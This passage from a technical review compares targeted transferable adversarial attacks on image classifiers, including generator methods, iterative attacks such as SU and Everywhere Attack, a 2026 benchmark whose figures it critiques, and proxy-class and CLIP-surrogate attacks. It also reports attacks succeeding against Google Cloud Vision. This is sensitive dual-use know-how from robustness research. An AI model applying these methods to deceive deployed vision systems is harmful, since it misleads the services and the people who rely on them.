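| Po+Trip (iterative) | 19.4 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| GAP | 71.7 | 47.9 | 16.2 |
| TTP | 81.6 | 68.7 | 45.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the source model, most of TTP's gain over Po+Trip comes from using a generator, since GAP also uses one and gets most of the same gain. TTP's new losses and altered copies matter much more with VGG-19. TTP also does not need source images from ImageNet. A generator trained on paintings reached 84.8% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, slightly more than the one trained on photographs.

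The rate from ResNet-50 was 77.5% to DenseNet-121 and 69.6% to VGG-19 on 100 target classes, one from each of 100 groups covering all of ImageNet. These rates are about 4 and 9 percentage points lower than with the original ten classes, which were probably somewhat easier than average.

Iterative attacks do much better than the table suggests when they have enough steps and a suitable loss. Zhao and colleagues compared TTP with the logit attack on ten targets. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, TTP scored higher, with 79.6% against 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and 78.6% against 72.5% on VGG-16. With four ResNets as surrogates, the logit attack scored higher, with 99.4% against 92.9% on DenseNet-121 and 97.7% against 89.6% on VGG-16.

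### One generator for a fixed list of classes

Training 1,000 TTP generators would be expensive, so Yang and colleagues train one generator to handle many target classes. It receives the image and a code for the target class. A small network turns the code into a list of numbers, which the generator combines with its features for the image. The perturbation is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \tanh(h),$$

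where *h* is the generator's unrestricted output. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within the budget without clipping. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy for the target class, so training needs neither labels nor images of that class.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and eight target classes, one such generator averaged 51.1% over six other undefended models. Eight separate TTP generators averaged 46.0% on the same models, and the logit attack averaged about 3%.

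A generator performs worse as its list of classes grows, so Yang and colleagues covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes with 20 generators of 50 classes each. These generators averaged 29.1% over the six models, compared with 2.0% for the logit attack. Both figures are transfer rates, since none of the six models was the surrogate. Longer class lists do not fully explain the drop from 51.1% to 29.1%, because the target classes also changed and the logit attack did worse on the new ones too.

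Each generator works better if its 50 classes are unlike one another. Yang and colleagues measure the similarity of two classes by comparing their weights in the surrogate's last layer, and favour sets with low similarities. The chance of selecting a set of two classes with similarity *s* is proportional to 1 − *s*², so a pair with similarity 0.1 is about five times as likely to be selected as a pair with similarity 0.9. When they grouped similar classes together, training went less well and transfer was worse, which they attribute to interference between the classes.

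The large lead over the logit attack is partly due to the surrogate, Inception-v3, which works poorly for iterative attacks. Still, cross-entropy works much better for training the generator than it does in iterative attacks from the same model. Yang and colleagues think that training on many images keeps the generator from fitting details of any one image. They scaled its perturbations to the full range of pixel values and fed them to other models without any photograph. DenseNet-201 assigned the target class an average probability of 0.46 and ResNet-152 assigned it 0.35, compared with less than 0.01 for perturbations from a momentum attack. The generator's perturbations contain patterns that other models associate with the target, even without an image.

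### An example image in place of a class code

A class code means nothing to a generator that never saw it in training. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Any Target Can be Offense*, therefore give their generator, GAKer, a picture of the target instead. The surrogate, without its final classification layer, turns this picture into a list of features, and the generator uses these features while altering the source image. With *F* the surrogate's features, *x′* the altered image, δ the perturbation and *x*ₜ the target picture, GAKer's loss is

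$$\big[1 - \cos(F(x'), F(x_t))\big] + 0.5\,\big[1 - \cos(F(\delta), F(x_t))\big].$$

The first term of the loss makes the altered image resemble the target picture in the surrogate's features. The second term does the same for the perturbation alone. The loss doesn't use class labels, so the attacker can use a picture of anything as the target.

Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes and kept the other 800 for testing. They compared it with Yang and colleagues' generator; ESMA, another label-based generator; and SU, a 300-step iterative attack that uses the logit loss and encourages parts of the perturbation to work like the whole. The table gives targeted transfer rates (%) from ResNet-50. The published averages include the surrogate, so the last column averages only the seven victims, which also include ResNet-152 and DeiT, another vision transformer.

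| Attack | Target classes | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT | CLIP | Seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU (iterative) | 200 seen | 81.2 | 75.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 41.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 200 seen | 64.6 | 52.1 | 24.1 | 16.4 | 6.7 | 35.6 |
| ESMA | 200 seen | 82.5 | 82.0 | 40.1 | 28.0 | 24.1 | 56.5 |
| GAKer | 200 seen | 82.0 | 82.2 | 34.3 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 53.3 |
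| GAKer | 800 unseen | 23.8 | 26.0 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 12.8 |

GAKer's average success rate on unseen classes is far above chance (0.1%) but only about a quarter of its average on seen classes. On the surrogate, the rate falls from 96.6% for seen classes to 41.7% for unseen ones. Yang and colleagues' generator stays at about chance on unseen classes, as expected for a network given an unfamiliar code. Its rate on seen classes may understate what it can do, because here one generator had to cover 200 classes instead of 50.

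The "unseen" classes were new only to the generator, GAKer. The surrogate was trained on all 1,000 classes, so its features already separated the 800 that GAKer was not trained on. A class unfamiliar to the surrogate could well be harder to target. The choice of target pictures also favoured the seen classes. For each seen class, Sun and colleagues used the training picture that the surrogate classified most confidently, but for each unseen class they picked one at random from ten fairly clear pictures.

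GAKer's success rate also varied widely among the 800 unseen classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Sun and colleagues report that it succeeded more than 50% of the time for most of these classes and hardly ever for some. If these rates were measured on ResNet-50 itself, the average of 41.7% means that the other classes averaged at most about 33%.

GAKer did poorly on unseen classes when trained on only 10 or 50 classes, but going from 200 to 500 brought little improvement. Training on dissimilar classes worked better than training on randomly selected ones, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments. GAKer also did slightly better when trained on the 325 clearest pictures of each class than on all 1,300.

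### Training costs and iterative attacks

On victims similar to the surrogate, such as DenseNet-121, a good iterative attack nearly matches the generators, with SU's success rate within two percentage points of those of ESMA and GAKer. The generators have a much larger advantage on Inception-v3 and the transformers, where GAKer's success rates on seen classes are at least twice SU's. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim would therefore gain most from a generator, provided its training covered the target class.

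Sharing one generator among many classes can lower the success rate for each class. On ten classes, with DenseNet-121 as the source model, ten separate TTP generators averaged 60.1% success over the seven victim models, compared with 54.6% for GAKer's single generator. With VGG-19 as the source, TTP averaged 28.2% and GAKer 15.8%. GAKer did better with ResNet-50, averaging 60.7% to TTP's 52.9%.

Sun and colleagues estimate how many hours of training on a single graphics card are needed to cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes when the attacker learns of them in five batches of 200.

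| Attack | Training time | Images needed of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | none | none |
| TTP | 13,100 hours | 1,300 |
| Yang and colleagues | 370 hours | none |
| GAKer | 132 hours | one, after training on 325 for each of 200 classes |

The five batches favour GAKer because the attacker must retrain a label-based generator for each batch. The table also does not account for GAKer's much lower success on the 800 classes it was not trained on.

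Once trained, generators are fast. Yang and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per image for their generator and 3.9 seconds for the logit attack on Inception-v3. For a small job, though, training takes longer than it saves. Based on Zhao and colleagues' timings, a 300-step iterative attack takes about 3 seconds per image, or 50 minutes for 1,000 images. Training one TTP generator takes 13.1 hours, long enough to attack nearly 16,000 images iteratively, and training GAKer takes 132 hours, long enough for about 160,000. The iterative attack ran on an older graphics card than the training did, so the true break-even points are probably higher.

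## Targeted transfer rates in the 2026 benchmark

The results so far come from separate papers that used different surrogates, step counts and victim models. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that runs many of these attacks under common settings, and 25 of its rows are for targeted attacks. It gives the broadest picture of how iterative attacks perform, although several of its figures need careful reading.

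The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless stated otherwise. The pictures are the usual 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with their assigned target labels, reduced from 299 to 224 pixels square. The budget is 16/255, and targeted attacks take 300 steps. The 12 victims are three other convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3), four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defences:

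- AT, a classifier trained on adversarial examples,
- HGD, which puts a denoising network in front of a classifier,
- RS, or randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the picture and takes a vote,
- NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations,
- DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model.

Wang and colleagues did not combine attacks from different categories. They ran most methods on top of the momentum attack alone, without the random resizing and gradient blurring that the methods' inventors usually added.

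### Attacks that vary the picture

Several of the attacks change the surrogate's input at each step so that the perturbation can't depend on one exact view. In object-based diverse input (ODI), the attacker pastes the current picture onto a randomly chosen 3D object, renders it from a random viewpoint under random lighting against a noisy background, and computes the gradient from the result. Byun, Cho, Kwon and colleagues (2022) introduced ODI in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*. They reasoned that people still recognise an image printed on an object, so a model that classifies the flat picture as the target class should also classify the rendering that way. They reported that ODI raised the average targeted success rate from 28.3% to 47.0%.

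SU, short for self-universality, compares the whole picture with a random part of it. With *c*(*x′*) a random crop of the attacked picture, enlarged again, and *F* the surrogate's features, the attacker lowers

$$J(x', t) + J(c(x'), t) - \lambda \cos\big(F(x'), F(c(x'))\big),$$

where λ sets the weight of the last term. The first two terms push both pictures towards the target class, and the last makes their features alike. The idea comes from universal perturbations. If a perturbation works on many images it also tends to transfer better between models, and crops of one picture are a cheap substitute for many images.

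Everywhere Attack goes further and tries to plant the target in every part of the picture. Zeng and colleagues proposed it after comparing attention maps, which mark the regions that contribute most to a model's score for a class. In their example, VGG-16 found the target "marmoset" in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 looked for it at the lower right of the image, and the attack failed to transfer. One step of their attack works like this:

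1. Randomly resize and pad the current picture.
2. Divide it into 16 blocks and choose nine at random.
3. For each chosen block, make a picture that keeps only that block and fills the rest with the dataset's mean colour.
4. Feed these nine pictures and the whole one to the surrogate, and compute the gradient of the target's loss over all ten.
5. Blur the gradient, add it to the running sum, and update and clip the perturbation.

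Each block therefore has to look like the target class on its own. When Zeng and colleagues started from a plain grey image and targeted the class "chickadee", the ordinary logit attack produced one large bird and Everywhere Attack produced at least four small ones.

They measured how much of the victim's attention region lay inside the surrogate's,

$$C = \frac{|A_v \cap A_s|}{|A_v|},$$

where *A*ᵥ and *A*ₛ are the two regions. Averaged over 200 images with VGG-16 as the surrogate, *C* rose from 0.38 to 0.65 for ResNet-50 and from 0.25 to 0.50 for Inception-v3. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because *C* also rises if the surrogate's region merely gets larger, and spreading the target over the whole picture would make it larger. A more convincing test would check whether the pictures with the biggest rise in *C* were the ones that began to transfer.

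Everywhere Attack also averages over ten varied inputs at every step, which could help for the same reason that random resizing does. One of Zeng and colleagues' results is consistent with this. Transfer hardly changed when they cut the picture into 16, 25 or 36 blocks, but it was worse with nine, where the attack uses every block at every step and the choice of blocks is no longer random. An attack that averaged ten random resizings per step would be a useful control.

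L2T, or "learn to transform", was designed for untargeted attacks. It learns during the attack which combination of transformations to apply at each step.

### Mixing in other pictures

Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) randomly mixes the features of the attacked picture with those of other, unaltered pictures inside the surrogate, after certain convolutional layers and every fully connected layer. If the target is "malamute" and the other picture shows a teapot, the perturbation has to make the surrogate recognise a malamute despite the teapot's features. Zeng and colleagues describe the unaltered pictures' features as competitors. A perturbation that only just reaches the target class on the surrogate will often fail when these features are mixed in, so the attack has to build a stronger version of the target.

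Everywhere Attack can be added to CFM or to most other iterative attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested it with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With random targets, it raised the average transfer rate over four victim models from 38.6% to 49.7% for the logit attack and from 60.9% to 69.8% for CFM. With the least likely class as the target, it raised the logit attack's rate from 25.8% to 36.1%. Zeng and colleagues call the improvement more remarkable for these hard targets. The relative gain is larger, but the gain in percentage points is about the same.

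The combination also worked on Google Cloud Vision. Zeng and colleagues sent it 100 pictures made with each attack and counted successes as Zhao and colleagues did. The logit attack succeeded on 6 pictures alone and 11 with Everywhere Attack, while CFM succeeded on 26 alone and 47 with Everywhere Attack. The logit attack's increase could easily be chance, but CFM's is about three standard errors if the two results are treated as independent.

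### Rates by type of victim

The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, calculated from the benchmark's per-model figures. L2T, OPS, DeCoWA and BSR were designed for untargeted attacks, but Wang and colleagues ran them with a target class. OPS applies random transformations and random noise, DeCoWA warps the image, and BSR shuffles and rotates blocks of it. IDAA mixes local regions of adversarial images, and FFT adjusts a finished adversarial example in the surrogate's feature space.

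| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 3 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | HGD | 4 other defences | All 12 victims | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 100.0 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 86.8 | 1.5 | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 60.5 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 0.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 24.3 | 23.2 | 70.0 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 37.7 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.7 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 37.7 |
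| DeCoWA | 100.0 | 19.2 | 30.9 | 27.5 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 23.8 |
| BSR | 100.0 | 22.7 | 30.1 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| ODI | 98.8 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 21.9 |
| Logit | 57.2 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 32.6 | 0.1 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| IDAA | 34.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| FFT | 97.3 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| SU | 100.0 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 10.8 |

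The published averages include success rates on the surrogate model, which raise the averages most for the attacks that transfer worst. Without the surrogate, SU's average falls by about two thirds. This also changes the ranking, because SU has a higher published average than IDAA but only about half of IDAA's success rate on the victim models.

Wang and colleagues write that Everywhere Attack is the best on nearly all the models and defences, but in their results L2T beats it on ten of the 12 victims and ties with it on AT and RS, where both attacks are at or near zero. They also write that input attacks designed for targeted use generally do better than untargeted designs, but on the seven undefended victims, their four targeted designs average 23.1% and their five untargeted designs 33.9%. Without the best attack of each kind, the averages are 12.9% for the targeted designs and 22.9% for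 the untargeted ones.

L2T's lead may partly reflect extra computation. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation an attack uses, because many recent attacks compute gradients for several copies of the picture at each step, but their own tables don't include this. Everywhere Attack, for example, processes ten pictures per step, while the plain momentum attack processes one. A fair test would give every attack the same number of gradient computations. The best generator, M3D, averages 43.3% over the same 12 victims, between the two.

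Wang and colleagues also conclude that, among attacks with special loss functions, changing a model's intermediate features consistently works better than changing the final logits. CFM's results support this, but FFT also works on intermediate features and does worse than the logit attack.

Success also varies a lot within each family of victims, so the division into convolutional networks and transformers is only a rough guide. Everywhere Attack reaches the target on 64.2% of pictures for VGG-16 and 44.5% for Inception-v3. Among the transformers, it reaches 72.6% for Visformer, 54.7% for Swin, 46.0% for PiT and only 23.0% for ViT. Visformer also has convolutional layers, which may explain why attacks from ResNet-50 succeed more often on it than on VGG-16. ViT is the hardest undefended victim for every attack in the table.

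The four defences other than HGD stop almost every attack except OPS. Everywhere Attack succeeds against AT on 0.2% of images, or two in 1,000, while random guessing would produce the target class for about one in 1,000. Among the other attacks in the table, the highest rate against any of these four defences is L2T's 2.9% on DiffPure. HGD gives little protection, with success rates much like those on undefended models.

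A low transfer rate on a defended model can mean that the attack transfers badly or that the model is hard to attack by any route. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) separates the two by dividing the transfer rate by the same attack's success rate when the examples are built on the victim model itself. The paper compares two ResNet-50s, one of them trained to resist attacks. With an untargeted attack and a budget of 4/255, examples built on the resistant model fooled it 32.2% of the time, while examples built on the ordinary model fooled it 0.4% of the time. The ratio is about 1%, so the low rate is mostly due to poor transfer, even though the two models have the same architecture. The benchmark has no such figures for its targeted attacks.

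### How OPS was scored

The only success formula in the benchmark is the untargeted one, which counts any wrong class as a success. Wang and colleagues can't have used it for most of the targeted results. AT misclassifies at least 39.7% of the images under every gradient-based untargeted attack they tried, so a targeted attack scored by this formula would also come out near 40%. Nearly all the targeted attacks score 0.2% or below against AT.

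OPS is the exception. The next table compares its rates on the defences with the range for the benchmark's untargeted gradient-based attacks and with the rates of the best other input attack in the targeted test.

| Defence | Untargeted attacks, range | OPS in the targeted test | Best other input attack, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 39.7–49.7 | 45.2 | 0.2 |
| RS | 26.2–43.5 | 36.3 | 0.1 |
| NRP | 42.3–81.6 | 48.8 | 2.7 |
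| DiffPure | 8.7–44.5 | 39.1 | 2.9 |
| HGD | 5.9–86.7 | 70.0 | 86.8 |

OPS has the kind of rates one would expect from the untargeted formula on all five defences, but not on undefended models. Its rate on VGG-16 is 19.7%, and a 300-step attack would surely make VGG-16 predict some wrong class more often than that. The most likely explanation is that the defence columns count any error in the OPS row alone, perhaps because someone ran the defences separately.

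It would be very strange for OPS to reach the chosen class more than twice as often on a model trained to resist attacks as on VGG-16. The figures could still be correct, because OPS is unusually effective against defences in the untargeted test, where it fools DiffPure 88.9% of the time and no other input attack exceeds 46.5%. Counting the target class in the saved examples would settle this. Until someone does, OPS's average over the seven undefended victims, 23.7%, is the safer figure. By that measure, OPS falls from third to fifth among the nine input attacks, behind BSR and DeCoWA.

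### Why the logit attack does so badly

In the benchmark, the logit attack reaches the target on only 57.2% of images, even on its own surrogate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, it reached 62.7% on VGG-16, a victim model. Weng and colleagues, who built on the same code and applied momentum, random resizing and blurring to every attack, got 62.4%. Like some other attacks, the logit attack can therefore give very different results in the benchmark than in other tests. The table sets the benchmark's figures beside those of Zeng and colleagues, who also used ResNet-50, the same images and a budget of 16, with 200 steps.

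| Attack | Experiment | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Zeng and colleagues | 61.9 | 9.1 | 13.4 |
| Logit | Benchmark | 22.8 | 19.4 | 10.5 |
| SU | Zeng and colleagues | 63.9 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| SU | Benchmark | 6.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| CFM | Zeng and colleagues | 77.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| CFM | Benchmark | 54.2 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| Everywhere with cross-entropy | Zeng and colleagues | 52.2 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
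| Everywhere with CFM | Zeng and colleagues | 81.9 | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Everywhere | Benchmark | 64.2 | 44.5 | 54.7 |

SU collapses in the benchmark because the default setting uses momentum alone. Zeng and colleagues combined SU with momentum, random resizing and blurring, as did *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced it. Wang and colleagues take the result as a sign that SU overfits the surrogate, but Liu, Peng and colleagues found that specialised losses in general fail without random distortion of the picture. The default setting also reverses a published ranking. The 2022 paper reported an average gain of 6% over ODI, but ODI does more than four times as well as SU in the benchmark. ODI includes its own random distortion, so it loses less when the attacker omits the others.

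The SU paper also found that adding SU to the logit loss helps little. The logit loss can grow without limit, while the similarity between the image's features and the crop's can't exceed 1, so the similarity term soon has very little effect.

But leaving out resizing and blurring can't explain the logit attack's result. Without them, an attack usually fits the surrogate more closely, so its success rate on the surrogate should be near 100%. In experiments by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, a loss almost identical to the logit loss succeeded on 98.9% of pictures on ResNet-50 even with all three additions. The benchmark's slightly smaller steps, 1.6/255 instead of 2/255, are also unlikely to matter over 300 iterations.

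The surrogate's weights are a more promising explanation. Wang and colleagues note that torchvision, a standard software library, now supplies ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which makes them more robust, and they recommend using these. If their own surrogate was one of these, it shared only its architecture with the ResNet-50 of 2021.

More robust weights would also fit the benchmark's lower rates on VGG-16 and higher rates on Inception-v3. Zeng and colleagues ran the logit attack from a ResNet-50 trained to be slightly resistant to attacks. Compared with an ordinary ResNet-50, it lowered the rate on VGG-16 from 61.9% to 55.9% and raised the rate on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%. The drop on VGG-16 is much smaller than the benchmark's, so more robust weights can't be the whole explanation unless the two kinds of training have rather different effects.

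The weights alone don't explain the failures on the surrogate either, because SU and Po+Trip reached the target on every picture there. SU uses cross-entropy, which lowers a rival class's logit as long as the rival is ahead. The logit loss depends only on the target's logit, so on a surrogate where a rival's logit tends to rise with the target's, the attack could keep raising both and never put the target first. Running the logit attack on the old and new weights, and recording which class ranks first when it fails, would test both parts of this explanation.

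The benchmark also doesn't specify which attack Everywhere was added to, although Zeng and colleagues designed the method as an addition to other attacks. With cross-entropy, they reached only 3.7% on ViT, 3.5% on PiT and 15.3% on Visformer, compared with 23.0%, 46.0% and 72.6% in the benchmark. Such large differences between two tests of nominally the same attack are a reason to trust comparisons within the benchmark more than its absolute rates, and to trust those comparisons only where the attacks had the same additions.

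### Ensembles

Wang and colleagues also tested six ensemble attacks. For untargeted ensembles, they used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. They don't list the surrogates for targeted ensembles, and the results suggest that the surrogates were not always the same four. RFCoA, for example, reaches at least 98.4% on three of the models but 5.9% on MobileNet-v2.

The published averages are hard to use because transfer rates vary so much between models. The basic ensemble attack averages 26.2%, which is higher than ODI's average. It reaches at least 98.9% on ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and 40.4% on VGG-16, but averages only 0.3% on the other nine models (four transformers and five defences).

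The untargeted version of the basic ensemble fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time. The targeted version, with 30 times as many steps, made them predict the chosen class 0.6% of the time. Sharma and colleagues similarly found in 2018 that a momentum attack on an ensemble almost never produced the target class on a model outside the ensemble until they added random resizing. Using several surrogates doesn't seem to make up for the lack of varied inputs, at least when all the surrogates are convolutional networks.

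Two methods do much better, and both change the surrogates themselves. SASD-WS trains the surrogate further so that its loss changes less sharply as its weights change, then uses a rescaled copy to imitate an ensemble. MBA samples many versions of a model from a distribution over its weights. Wang and colleagues name SASD-WS as the best ensemble attack, with an average of 42.2% to MBA's 40.5%. MBA is slightly ahead on the transformers, with 40.7% to 38.0%. If the ensemble contained only convolutional networks, neither method can have used these transformers as surrogates. Both methods are behind L2T and Everywhere Attack, which needed only one surrogate.

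Of the other two attacks, SVRE reached the target on only 9.2% of pictures for ResNet-50, and AdaEA on only 0.5% for VGG-16. If these models were among their surrogates, the attacks mostly failed even without having to transfer, so their low rates on other models are weak evidence about transfer. Both attacks were designed for untargeted use and may need different settings to reach a chosen class.

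### Tests from June and July 2026

Two later papers tested targeted transfer from ResNet-50 at the same budget and got much lower rates. Wang, Zheng and colleagues mainly study defended models, but they first compared attacks on undefended ones. They argue that untargeted tests with a budget of 16/255 overstate transfer, because a large perturbation can damage the image enough to cause errors in models that share no particular weakness. Targeted tests largely avoid this problem, since general damage rarely makes a model predict the chosen class.

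The 2026 benchmark used ten steps per attack and 500 images that every model classified correctly. The victim models were ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network, and two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. MEF, AWT and BFA are recent attacks designed for untargeted use. Targeted transfer rates are given as percentages.

| Attack | Untargeted, victims | Targeted, surrogate | Targeted, victims |
|---|---|---|---|
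| PGD | 6.2 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 61.8 | 1.6 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 27.0 | 0.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 100.0 | 11.7 |

Three attacks that fooled the victim models about half of the time almost never made them predict the target class. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to weaker transfer rather than failed optimisation, because many attacks still succeed on the surrogate. That holds for PGD and OPS, but AWT and BFA failed on most images even on the surrogate, so their low transfer rates are at least partly due to incomplete optimisation. The attacks ran for ten steps, and Zhao and colleagues have criticised such short runs.

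OPS is again the exception, here on undefended models and with a correctly targeted formula. Its 10.6% on ViT-B after ten steps is close to its 13.0% on ViT in the benchmark after 300, which gives some support to the benchmark's OPS results on undefended models. Ten steps of OPS already involve a lot of computation, because each step accumulates gradients from many transformed copies. With the perturbation budget reduced to 4/255, OPS averaged 0.3% and every other attack averaged 0.0%.

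*The Scissors Effect* (2026) tested whether random resizing always improves transfer. It used the momentum attack on 1,000 images with random targets, with five random seeds per test. When the attack used an ordinary ResNet-50 as its source model, random resizing raised the targeted transfer rate from 0.2% to 0.7% on Swin-B and from 0.6% to 1.2% on Inception-v3. When the source was a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks, resizing lowered the rate from 2.7% to 1.8% on Swin-B and from 5.2% to 3.6% on Inception-v3.

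The changes are small in percentage points, but on both victims they go in opposite directions for the two surrogates. If the same holds for the benchmark's stronger transformations, its ranking of the attacks could depend on the choice of surrogate. Repeating the targeted tests with a resistant ResNet-50 as the surrogate would show whether L2T keeps its lead.

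## Victim models with different or changing class lists

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every undefended victim model uses the same 1,000 ImageNet classes as the surrogate. Outside such tests, a victim may have different classes, gain new ones over time, or output sentences instead of labels. One of the two models may then have no exact match for the attacker's target class, so experimenters have to decide which outputs count as a successful attack.

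### Matching labels by meaning

Google Cloud Vision's labels did not correspond to ImageNet's classes, which is why Zhao and colleagues accepted labels with similar meanings in the test described earlier. They checked the ten highest-ranked labels for each picture. With *R* the set of returned labels and ≈ standing for "means the same or nearly the same as", their two criteria were

- targeted success: *r* ≈ *t* for at least one label *r* in *R*,
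- untargeted success: *r* ≈ *y* for no label *r* in *R*.

The targeted criterion is looser than usual, because the target can appear anywhere among ten labels and a neighbouring class also counts. The untargeted criterion is stricter, because none of the ten labels can be the true class or a neighbour of it. The logit attack had 18 targeted and 51 untargeted successes on 100 pictures. With one label per picture and exact matching, it would probably have had fewer targeted successes and more untargeted ones.

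The rule also lets an adversarial example count as a targeted success without counting as an untargeted one. If a model's labels for a husky picture include both "dog" and "aircraft", the attack has reached its target, "airliner", but the picture has kept its true class. This can't happen when a model gives only one label.

The service labeled all 100 original pictures correctly, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how often the target or a similar label also appeared before the attack. That count would show how many of the 18 were accidental. The figures are also out of date, since they describe the service as it was in 2021.

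### No classes in common

If the surrogate has no class for the target, the attacker needs a stand-in, or proxy class. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, choose it as follows:

1. Run unaltered pictures from each of the surrogate's classes through the victim.
2. Record the share of pictures from each surrogate class that the victim assigns to each of its own classes.
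3. For the target class, choose a surrogate class whose pictures the victim often mistakes for it.
4. Make an ordinary targeted example for that proxy class on the surrogate.

"Lizard" can stand in for "snake", for example, because victims trained on snakes but not lizards often classify lizard pictures as snakes. Finding these matches requires querying the victim, but only with unaltered pictures, and the attacker needs only the predicted class. The matches were much the same for different victim architectures. They were also mostly intuitive, so an attacker might be able to guess them.

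The experimenters grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones and gave 15 to the surrogates and 15 to the victims. In their first test, the surrogates and victims each had some kinds of dog, cat and vehicle. The second test was harder because the surrogates had all the dogs and the victims had all the cats. They optimised each example on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together, with ten steps and a maximum perturbation of 16/255, and tested it on six victims.

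One study compared the momentum attack with the feature distribution attack (FDA), which works on the surrogate's intermediate layers. FDA first trains small classifiers to estimate, from a layer's features, the probability that a picture belongs to the proxy class. It then changes the picture to raise this probability and move the features away from those of the original. FDA doesn't use the surrogate's final class boundaries, which separate classes that the victim doesn't have.

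The table gives the percentage of examples that the victims misclassified, followed by the percentage assigned to the target class.

| Test | Target on the victim | Proxy on the surrogate | Momentum | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | any dog | spaniel | 27.6 / 13.8 | 75.4 / 69.2 |
| First | large vehicle | small vehicle | 26.3 / 6.2 | 75.8 / 65.3 |
| First | snake | lizard | 31.6 / 12.3 | 69.8 / 56.5 |
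| First | beetle | insect | 29.6 / 8.1 | 68.0 / 32.0 |
| First | beetle | spider | 24.5 / 2.5 | 45.9 / 5.7 |
| First | large vehicle | boat | 25.2 / 1.1 | 59.9 / 2.1 |
| Second | large vehicle | train | 29.5 / 8.1 | 60.8 / 44.8 |
| Second | spider | insect | 28.2 / 7.0 | 55.7 / 44.4 |
| Second | fungus | fruit | 25.5 / 2.2 | 51.7 / 5.6 |

Across all tested pairs, FDA's targeted rate averages 32.5% in the first test and 21.1% in the second, compared with 7.3% and 5.2% for the momentum attack. These rates are not comparable with ordinary ImageNet results, because the victims have only 15 classes and either of two classes satisfies the "any dog" target.

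The choice of proxy matters a great deal. Small vehicles and boats both had strong matches with "large vehicle", but the FDA rate was 65.3% with small vehicles and 2.1% with boats. The boat attack caused many errors but did not steer them towards the target. If the victims' errors had been spread evenly over the 14 wrong classes, about 4.3% of the examples would have been classified as "large vehicle".

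Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match is not enough for transfer but is probably necessary. They tested only pairs with strong matches, so they have no direct evidence that a strong match is necessary.

FDA's lead may also be partly due to its competitor's weak settings of ten steps and no random resizing. In Zhao and colleagues' test without a perturbation budget, a later version of FDA reached 65.8% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, slightly less than the 69.3% that cross-entropy reached with 200 steps and random resizing. However, those models shared a class list, and the surrogate's class boundaries may be a worse guide when the lists differ.

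A larger test transferred attacks from ImageNet models to models trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. FDA averaged 43.7% on the eight targets whose class was on both lists and 26.4% on the 12 that needed a proxy. The two groups overlapped widely. "Barn" is on both lists and reached only 20.9%, while "campsite", with "mountain tent" as its proxy, reached 59.5%. Having the exact class on the surrogate seems to help, but it seems to matter less than the differences between individual targets.

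### A surrogate that reads class names

CLIP has no fixed class list, so an attacker can supply the names of the victim's classes and use it as a classifier. Xu and colleagues tested this classifier as a surrogate for ImageNet models. Their target class was always "hen", and their default perturbation budget was 32/255, twice the usual one. The table gives average targeted transfer rates in per cent. CGNC is a generator that takes a target class as input, and UnivIntruder is Xu and colleagues' own attack.

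| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | CLIP surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 40.6 | 9.4 |
| FFT | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| CGNC | 66.9 | 28.2 |
| UnivIntruder | not tested | 69.7 |

The three older attacks do much worse with CLIP. The missing class list may not be the reason, because CLIP also differs from ResNet-50 in its training data and architecture. But with CLIP, whose image encoder here was a vision transformer (ViT), CGNC improved from 27.5% to 60.7% against other ViTs.

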